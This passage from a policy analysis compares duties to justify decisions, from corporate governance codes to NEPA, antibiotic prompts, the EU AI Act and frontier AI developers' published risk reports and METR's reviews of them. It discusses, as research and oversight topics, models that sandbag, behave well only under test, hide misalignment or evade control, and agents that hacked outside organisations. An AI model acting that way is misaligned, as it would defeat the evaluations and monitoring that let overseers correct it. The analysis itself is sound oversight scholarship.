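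The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the companies, but *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, put their number at more than thirty. It reported that the questions on copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. If that is right, the companies that had explained least faced more scrutiny, as one would hope under a rule of this kind.

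The best-known requests went to two companies that had signed the Code, so signing did not exempt them from having to explain themselves. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient.

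Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A company whose model escapes from a test before release could therefore argue that Article 55 didn't yet apply. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. If the narrow reading prevails, the Act will have a large gap in its scope, because developers may run some of their most dangerous tests before release.

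In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first claim was an exaggeration, because the main high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and no fine or recall seems to have followed by early December. The requests are evidence that the Commission reads what companies send and asks for more when it is dissatisfied. There is no public evidence yet that any company tests or secures its models differently as a result.

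### Paperwork and new methods

Critics often say that rules like these reward paperwork, which large companies with compliance departments produce most easily. This criticism is strongest for Article 6, under which a provider can meet its duty with a document that nobody else reads. It is weaker for Article 55, which requires companies to evaluate their models and secure them against theft, which paperwork alone can't achieve. But the Commission mostly sees a company's own account of its tests unless it uses its power to evaluate the model.

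Defenders reply that an equivalence requirement leaves room for new methods. The standards for high-risk AI were so late that the EU postponed part of the Act, and testing methods will keep changing after the standards appear. A rule that required one test could keep companies using it for years after better ones existed. Under Article 41, a company that has a better test can use it immediately. Regulators may also learn from such departures, as the UK corporate governance code's drafters did when companies kept refusing to follow one of its provisions.

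This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much harder it is to depart from the official method than to follow it. A company that uses the official method gets the presumption of conformity, while one with a new method has to persuade somebody that it works. A large developer can afford to do that, or to run both tests. A start-up with ten employees may use the official method even if it knows a better one, which would be reflexive compliance. Allowing new methods also helps less if the reviewer can't recognise a good one, and many high-risk systems may have no outside reviewer before sale.

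### What deployers have to explain

None of these three provisions binds a hospital that simply buys its triage software. The Act's duties on deployers mostly concern how they use a high-risk system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and have competent people oversee it. Before first using the system, public bodies and some private ones must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights, and public authorities must enter a summary of the assessment in the EU database. These duties start in December 2027 for the listed areas.

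The omnibus made some of this easier. The AI Office will write a questionnaire for the rights assessment, and deployers can reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The European Union also softened the staff training duty, so deployers and providers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

As with certified medical devices, a hospital can meet all these duties without explaining why it chose one system over a better-assured one. The exemption in Article 6 could even steer hospitals toward less-assured systems. The duties on how a hospital uses a system apply only if the system is high-risk, so the hospital has less work to do when the provider has claimed the exemption. In the model, this adds to *B*, the value to the deployer of the less-assured option. But a hospital can't always avoid the heavier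 duties, because if it turns a general chatbot into a triage tool, it can become the provider of a high-risk system itself.

In one narrow case, the Act does require deployers to explain why an alternative wouldn't work. Article 4a, which the omnibus added, lets providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. They must record why this was strictly necessary and "why that objective could not be achieved by processing other data." A hospital that used ethnicity data to check whether its software underrated how urgently patients from one group needed care would have to explain why anonymised or synthetic data weren't good enough. But the article doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias, so a hospital that didn't check wouldn't have to explain anything under it.

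## Frontier AI developers: published safety frameworks and risk reports

The companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing reasons for their safety decisions before any law required it. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks. A typical framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. It also describes how the company will test for these abilities and which safeguards the company will add if a model has them.

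Each company wrote its own framework and could change or ignore it without breaking any AI-specific law. California changed that with SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers for a safety framework.

### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger,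 how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or evades control. Triage software that missed emergencies one patient at a time would fall outside the definition.

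When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

California's act doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach. A developer writes its own standard and can rewrite it, whereas a company that departs from the UK's corporate governance code is departing from a standard that somebody else wrote. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days." The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act doesn't define a material modification.

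The developer can therefore change its framework first and write its reasons up to a month later, when its policy staff may only be defending a decision already made. The act also assigns no official to judge whether the reasons are good.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report or makes a misleading statement risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so *L* in the earlier model is small unless bad publicity adds to it. SB 53 does more to raise the chance of getting caught, because it protects employees responsible for managing safety risks when they report violations.

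Punishing a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate testing", for example, is much harder to break than a commitment to ten days of outside testing. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, accuses Anthropic of something similar in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says it was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on internal use of its models, alongside its main policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. If Calvin is right, California will find the weaker document easier to enforce than the main policy.

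In February 2026, Fortune reported an early accusation under SB 53, in which a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model's cyber abilities as high-risk, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misbehaviour by models at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied. A developer that writes its own framework is also the first to interpret it, and ambiguous wording usually works in the developer's favour.

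A developer could also avoid the act's duties for a model by training it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if it were as capable as models above that computing threshold. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, which closes one loophole. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

### What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, until the safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do this unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

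The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces two kinds of public document. A roadmap sets safety goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them but does not have to stop if it misses them. A risk report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why, with outside review in some cases.

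Anthropic replaced its commitment to stop if its safeguards were inadequate with something closer to comply-or-explain. It now gives readers an argument about its safeguards that they can examine.

In Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defends Anthropic's wider strategy by saying that the company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. In the model, this makes *B*, the value of going ahead, enormous, because it includes both Anthropic's commercial position and the influence it hopes to have on everyone else. The effort of writing a report can't outweigh that. The report could still change a decision if writing it alarmed Anthropic's staff, or if a reader had the power to act on it.

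There is a reasonable case for the change. A promise that a company would drop when it became expensive gives little protection, and it may reassure people who ought to be worried. Anthropic has also since reported slowing some of its training to improve safety, as has OpenAI (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Both did so after a wave of incidents in which AI models misbehaved, so embarrassment and alarm probably influenced them more than the duty to write reports did.

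### The argument that risk was low

Anthropic published its second risk report of 2026 in August, covering February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and raises the company's rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low." Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," which a model would need to do serious damage unnoticed. Three others concern how the models tend to behave. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior in all contexts, and it expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

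Anthropic also claims that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the model had severe hidden misalignment everywhere. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has thought of the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

The structure resembles a safety case. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024) sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic uses the first three. It also asked its model Claude to review the assessment, though a model's opinion of whether models like it are safe shouldn't count for much.

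Anthropic gives four arguments for its conclusion that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely," based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together, the arguments can justify more confidence if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine at least two of the arguments at once, those based on behavioural tests and on experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

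The report also contained admissions that Anthropic could have been tempted to leave out. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it relied on to limit help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it raised its estimate of that risk for both the past and the present. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to other disclosures, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored AI agents use sensitive resources. These details make the report more than a sales document, but they also suggest that Anthropic's safeguards sometimes weren't working when it believed they were.

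### What the outside reviewer saw

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since October 2025. That month, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for later obligations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for that trial.

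Four reviews followed in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case for the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the eight claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November.

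| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Some of the supporting claims were weak |
| May, automated research | Very low | Agreed, using other evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October, misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
| November, automated research | Low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

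METR accepted Anthropic's rating all four times but found serious fault with the reasoning in most cases. A reader who looked only at the third column would miss that criticism.

The October review shows why the reasoning matters. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They were therefore relying mostly on something like the first of the eight claims. That claim will weaken as models get more capable, and the rating will then depend on the other claims, which can't yet support it.

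METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the published text. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The two versions differ most clearly on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published sentence was accurate but omitted the uncertainty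 that a regulator would most want to know about.

METR also caught a simpler error in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about what its model could do and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating research in any key field after its release. Anthropic was expected to revise the public text after the review, so the criticism probably changed what the company wrote, but that doesn't show whether it changed how the company ran its next survey.

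### What METR could not do

METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, and it sees what Anthropic agrees to show it. For the October review, Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions. Both sides deserve credit for that, but even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious.

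The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. METR now has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

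In the first assessment under these terms, METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the arrangement is too weak to count as oversight. METR is small, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's blunt criticism of the August report is some evidence against capture, but its lack of authority would be a problem even without those ties.

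Regulators of other dangerous industries can keep a facility shut if they doubt it is safe. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to a regulator, and they can't run an installation until the regulator accepts it. The operator therefore bears the full burden of justification. Anthropic's risk reports take the form of a safety case, but Anthropic can keep running its models even if METR has doubts.

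### When a test finds nothing

Much of the case that a model can't cause a catastrophe rests on tests that look for a dangerous ability and don't find it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to list and defend each assumption behind such tests.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It can't ask anyone to make one, so it gives the model several hundred questions about laboratory problems. The model scores well below human experts, and the developer concludes that it is safe to release. At least four things have to be true for the low score to support that conclusion:

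- The developer has thought of the right threats. If a novice's main difficulty is buying the materials without attracting attention, questions about laboratory technique miss it.
- The questions are a good substitute for the real task. A model might do badly on written questions and still be very useful to someone who can send it photographs of a failed experiment.
- The testers got the best out of the model. A determined user may write better prompts, add software tools or train the model further.
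- The model didn't deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on these assumptions. Let *d* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, and let *s* be the probability that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result is:

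*d*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of danger before the test, *d*, is 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that the test works only if all four assumptions hold, and that they hold or fail independently. If the developer is 90% sure of each assumption, the probability that the test works, *s*, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a clean result cuts the probability of danger from 10% to about 3.7%. If the developer is only 60% sure of each, *s* falls to about 13% and a clean result cuts the probability of danger only to 8.8%, so it provides almost no evidence of safety. A summary saying that the model "showed no dangerous capability" would read the same in both cases.

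Under a declare-and-justify rule, the developer would have to give evidence for each assumption. To show that its testers measured the model's full ability, it could hire an outside team to try to beat their score. To check that the test questions reflect practical ability, it could watch novices attempt harmless laboratory work with the model's help. It could check for sandbagging by training the model briefly on similar questions and seeing whether its score jumps. It would also have to state how long the result should remain valid, because new tools can make an old model more capable.

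This would have given readers of a typical release document a list of the assumptions behind the developer's assessments. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but not such a list. A reviewer who has the list can focus on the weakest assumption, as METR did when it questioned whether a small staff survey could measure how much AI was speeding up research.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulation built on these tests should halt development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer fails to justify the assumptions. They think many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present. If they are right, a strict regulator might have to halt some frontier development immediately. In the model, *q* would be close to 1, and the rule would work much like a ban, with the same pressure on developers to argue that their models fall outside it.

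People who think catastrophe is a serious possibility will see that as the purpose of the rule. Others will object that no test can rule out every hidden ability, so a regulator could stop any model it disliked. They disagree partly about how much evidence is enough, which neither the developer nor the tester can settle alone. A regulator could also start by requiring only disclosure of the list, and decide later which gaps should stop a release.

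### Advocacy and secrecy

A developer that writes its own justification wants to conclude that its system is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

The standard warning is the case of a British Nimrod surveillance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was riddled with errors, and that the people producing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and treated the document as paperwork. The plane had flown for decades without such a disaster. METR's acceptance of some of Anthropic's ratings has relied on the similar fact that released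 models haven't yet caused a catastrophe.

The usual reply is that an interested party can still make a good argument, and that a written argument is easier to attack than an unexplained decision. Courts work this way, with advocates on both sides. But the reply depends on an opponent having access to the evidence. SB 53's ban on misleading statements helps a little, although it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably not violate the ban.

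Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, thinks checking companies' safety arguments is valuable but that the evidence has to come first. She says the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. For now she mainly wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the company. This answers Leveson's objection better than a tidier safety case would, because investigators who didn't build the model have less reason to hope it is safe.

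Anthropic says, however, that publishing some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. A report that explained exactly which requests the company's filters failed to catch would help anyone trying to get past them.

SB 53 requires developers to justify secrecy too. A developer may redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers can also give evaluators such as METR confidential access, so that they can read about a weak filter, for example, without the weakness being made public.

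Both answers work better for security than for competition. According to METR, Anthropic described the November redactions as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason isn't purely selfish, since speeding up rivals might be dangerous, but it could cover almost anything interesting about how a frontier company works. Cotra argues that companies mostly learn about each other's safety practices from what they publish, and that the industry can't develop common standards without that detail. METR did, however, publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. SB 53's five-year rule covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act, so it may not require Anthropic to keep what it removed from METR's.

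## What separates the cases that changed behaviour from those that did not

The effort that goes into a justification is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, and there is no public evidence that it changed a decision about training or releasing a model. In the antibiotic trial, doctors typed a few words of justification, and prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than in the control practices. The table compares the seven cases on features that might be better guides, using NEPA as it stood before December 2026.

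| Case | Default option | Who must justify | Reviewer | Power to refuse | Scope exit | Box-ticking seen | Measured change in conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK company code | Follow the code | Listed company | Shareholders | No, but they can vote against directors | Hard | Boilerplate, reflexive compliance | Pension departures down to 3 in 100 companies | Moderate |
| NEPA | None in the strict sense | Federal agency | Judges | Yes, by halting the project | Possible, sometimes by changing the project | Vague forecasts, defensive length | Alternatives modified in 78 of 108 reviews | Weak to moderate |
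| EU medical devices | No hazardous plasticiser; a certified device | Manufacturer; hospital | Certifying body; national authority | Yes | Hard for plasticisers | Unknown, as files are private | No public data | Very weak |
| Antibiotic prompt | No antibiotic | Doctor | Colleagues | No | Easy | Boilerplate | 7 points less prescribing | Strong |
| US federal AI | Seven safeguards | Agency | OMB, press, campaigners | Little used | Easy | Scope exit, thin reasons | A few systems retired | Weak |
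| EU AI Act | High-risk rules, official specifications, Code of Practice | Provider | Commission, national authorities | Yes, partly in force | Fairly easy | None yet | Too early | None |
| Frontier developers | Their own frameworks | Developer | California's Attorney General, METR, public | No, only fines | Easy, by rewriting the framework | Ambiguous commitments | None clearly due to the duty | Weak |

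The two European cases have no results, so they should not be counted as failures. That leaves five cases that can help test why some duties change behaviour.

### A reviewer who can refuse

Under NEPA, a judge could stop a dam, and environmental specialists inside the agencies used that threat to get projects changed. Judges seldom know much about ecology. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how laws of this kind addressed that problem by requiring agencies to publish and defend their scientific reasoning, so that interested parties could understand it and object. Opponents found the weak points in that reasoning, and the court could act on them.

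The antibiotic prompt is the clearest evidence against this explanation, because it worked even though nobody could refuse the prescription. A power to refuse seems unnecessary when whoever is choosing gains little by departing from the default. That power may not be enough either. Certifying bodies can keep a device off the European market, but no public data show that companies use less of the plasticiser DEHP as a result.

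It also matters who can grant exceptions. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its prohibitions on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule with an "off switch" isn't a rule, and that the waivers need no independent review and never expire. Waivers must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. But the officer works for the deployer, and OMB's 2025 memo also gives chief AI officers the job of promoting AI adoption, so the officer has less reason to refuse than a judge does.

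### A clear default and a known alternative

A doctor who sees the antibiotic prompt knows what the default is and can follow it with one click. The company code allows a more detailed test because some of its provisions introduced new practices and others repeated what companies already did.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), an earlier version of their study of 245 companies, tracked compliance with eight provisions from 1998 to 2004. Average compliance rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. Two of the provisions required things that the earlier Cadbury code had not. One limited directors' contracts or notice periods to one year, where Cadbury had allowed three, and compliance with it rose from 35% to 80%. The other required companies to name a senior independent director, and compliance with it rose from 57% to 92%. These figures imply that average compliance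 with the other six provisions rose only from about 87% to 93%.

The other six demands started closer to full compliance, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Companies closed about half of the remaining gap on those six, compared with 69% and 81% on the two newer demands. Both newer demands were specific, and companies could meet them without devising their own approach. However, investors were also pressing for shorter contracts at the time, so the clear default was not the only influence on companies.

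NEPA counts against this explanation. It had no default in the strict sense, yet agencies modified their alternatives in 78 of 108 reviews. Requiring agencies to compare several designs may have partly served the purpose of a default, by ensuring that they had a less harmful option to consider. A clear default also helps less if nobody knows whether the alternative is safe, as with some of the substitutes for DEHP.

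### Reasons given before the decision

The laboratory evidence strongly favours asking people for reasons before they commit themselves, and NEPA comes closest to doing so. Under NEPA, an agency has to finish its review before it approves a project, and many projects changed during the review. California's SB 53 lets a frontier developer publish its reasons up to 30 days after it changes its safety framework.

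A duty to explain can change behaviour even when the explanation comes after the decision. British companies cut executive pensions under a rule that asked for an explanation in the annual report, after the year had ended. The prompt asking doctors to justify an antibiotic also appeared after they had ordered the drug. Boards and doctors both faced the duty repeatedly, so they could anticipate it. That is harder with decisions people make only once.

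Even when a rule requires justification before deployment, the justification may come afterwards. US agencies are supposed to complete an impact assessment before deploying a high-impact system. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), immigration officers had been using the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify since May 2025, but ICE was still working on its assessment the following January. The deadline for documenting the safeguards was more than two months away. By then, an unfavourable assessment would have meant withdrawing a tool that officers already relied on.

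### Visibility to people whose opinion matters

The antibiotic prompt is the best case for this explanation because doctors knew that their colleagues could read what they typed. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, also supports it. The review found that measures involving accountability and performance feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions for children more consistently than digital tools alone. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of writing a justification, and the main antibiotic trial can't separate the effect of embarrassment from that of inconvenience.

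Homeland Security's AI inventory is evidence against the idea that publicity changes behaviour. The inventory was public, and journalists and campaigners read it. In its next update, the department still removed safeguard information from two entries without explaining either change. As Bowman told FedScoop, once the department decides that a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner." Defenders of the publicity explanation could reply that the department may not care much what campaigners think. But that reply makes the explanation hard to disprove, because they can say the wrong people were watching whenever publicity fails.

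Company boards are a fairer test because shareholders can remove directors. Even so, Arcot and colleagues found no explanation at all for 17% of departures from the code. Companies tended to repeat the same poor explanation for years and then switch straight to compliance. Shareholders seemed indifferent to the quality of explanations, although it would have helped them choose investments, since returns among companies that departed from the code differed significantly with how well they explained why. Boards seem to have responded much more to how visible the departure was than to how visible their reasons were.

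### A costly way out of scope

Federal agencies made 110 determinations that a listed AI use wasn't high-impact, but granted hardly any waivers. This is the best evidence that organisations prefer the easier way to avoid a requirement. Homeland Security relied heavily on these determinations. In January 2026 it had 46 among its active systems, according to FedScoop, compared with 51 high-impact uses. The rest of the government had roughly one determination for every six high-impact uses.

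One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and not a principal basis for decisions, although a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

All these agencies worked under the same memo, so the formal requirements for using the exit don't explain why Homeland Security used it so much more. Its work may include more borderline systems, or it may have had more to lose by accepting the safeguards. Some determinations at other agencies look reasonable. NASA told FedScoop it had assessed three possible high-impact uses and found that none met the definition.

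The antibiotic prompt is an exception here too. Doctors could easily have avoided it by relabelling, but explaining was just as quick, and the pilot found no sign of widespread relabelling. An easy way to avoid a rule therefore does the most damage when explaining openly is burdensome, and the least when leaving the rule's scope means making the project less harmful, as it sometimes did under NEPA.

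### The cases in terms of the model

None of the five explanations fits every case, partly because each leaves out how much the chooser wants the disfavoured option. In the earlier model, this is *B*, the option's extra value, which the chooser weighs against the expected loss from explaining openly, *c* + *qL*, and from escaping the rule, *e* + *rM*.

| Case | Explaining openly | Escaping the rule | What best accounts for the result |
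|---|---|---|---|
| UK company code | *c* is low; *q* rises when large investors object; *L* is a hostile vote | *e* is low for a false claim of compliance; *r* is high for plain facts; *M* is embarrassment | *q* |
| NEPA before December 2026 | *c* is very high; *q* is moderate; *L* is a stopped project | *e* can include a less harmful design; *r* is moderate; *M* is a delayed project | *L* |
| EU medical devices | *c* is high for makers; *q* is unknown for them and near zero for hospitals; *L* is high | *e* is very high for DEHP, so *r* and *M* hardly matter | No result; *q* is the main unknown |
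| Antibiotic prompt | *c* is a few seconds; *q* and *L* are small | *e* is a few seconds; *r* is modest; *M* is a misleading medical record | *c* and *qL* are small, but *B* is smaller |
| US federal AI | *c* is moderate and recurs yearly; *q* and *L* are low | *e*, *r* and *M* are all low | *e* |
| EU AI Act | *c* is moderate; *q* is unknown; *L* can be enormous | *e* is a written assessment; *r* is unknown; *M* is often little more than late compliance | No result yet; *q* and *r* are the main unknowns |
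| Frontier developers | *c* is a long report; *q* is low; *L* is a modest fine and bad publicity | *e* is low; *r* and *M* are close to zero, because rewriting a framework is legal | *L* is far too small for such a large *B* |

The size of *B* explains the widest contrast in the table. A few seconds and a little embarrassment outweigh what a doctor gains from an unnecessary prescription, while a $1 million fine hardly matters to a company deciding whether to stay at the frontier of AI. *B* may also explain which departures from the company code persist. The FRC's 2026 review found that the most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and annual reviews of the board's performance. The chair has an interest in the first two and considerable influence over the board.

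Pensions don't fit that pattern, since executives lost money and companies complied anyway. Large investors were campaigning on pensions, which raised *q* and plausibly explains the compliance. But the model has seven adjustable quantities and only five results to fit, so someone can use it to explain almost any result afterwards.

A better test would be to predict the effect of the change to NEPA. If *L* was the main reason agencies altered projects, they should alter fewer now that Congress has cut *L* sharply. If they keep altering projects at the old rate, habit, professional standards or public comment mattered more than they do in the model.

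### Which comparisons survive

These seven cases are well known, and justification duties tend to become well known by succeeding, failing conspicuously or ending up in court. There is no full list of such duties from which to draw a fair sample. Some of the literature has the same problem. *NEPA Success Stories*, an official collection, includes the Cross-Florida Barge Canal, which the Army Corps began building in 1964, before White House officials studied its environmental effects. A collection of successes can't show how often the law succeeds. Other work covers a single project. For example, Randolph and Ortolano's *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives* examines the Corps' plans for the Carmel River.

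Background trends are hard to correct for because they can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. Without control groups, the antibiotic trial would have overstated the prompt's effect, and the later trial with older patients would have missed most of the alert's effect on PSA testing. The figures for company pensions and environmental reviews could be too high or too low, so no standard discount will fix them.

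Much of the evidence on federal AI measures compliance. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found that agencies had left about 71% of the safeguard fields blank for their 445 high-impact uses and reported an established appeals process for only 16. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work, and an agency could fill in every field without running another test.

Only the antibiotic case used random assignment, and it involved small decisions by individual doctors rather than large ones by organisations. A National Academies publication on intelligence analysis warned that accountability is not a cure-all and called for controlled field trials of any reforms. Such trials are possible for organisations too, and OMB, for example, could have introduced its safeguards at randomly chosen agencies first.

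Ranking the cases against each other would be rash given these weaknesses. A doctor treating a cold and an agency planning a dam differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to one feature of the rule. Comparisons within a case are safer because more stays the same.

The strongest comparison is between doctors who saw the antibiotic prompt and those who didn't. After the researchers switched the prompt off, the gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 within a year, which is further evidence that the prompt had caused the gap. The comparison between old and new provisions of the company code is also fairly reliable, because the same companies faced both over the same years. It is evidence that a specific new default can change conduct, but not that the duty to explain did so without pressure from investors.

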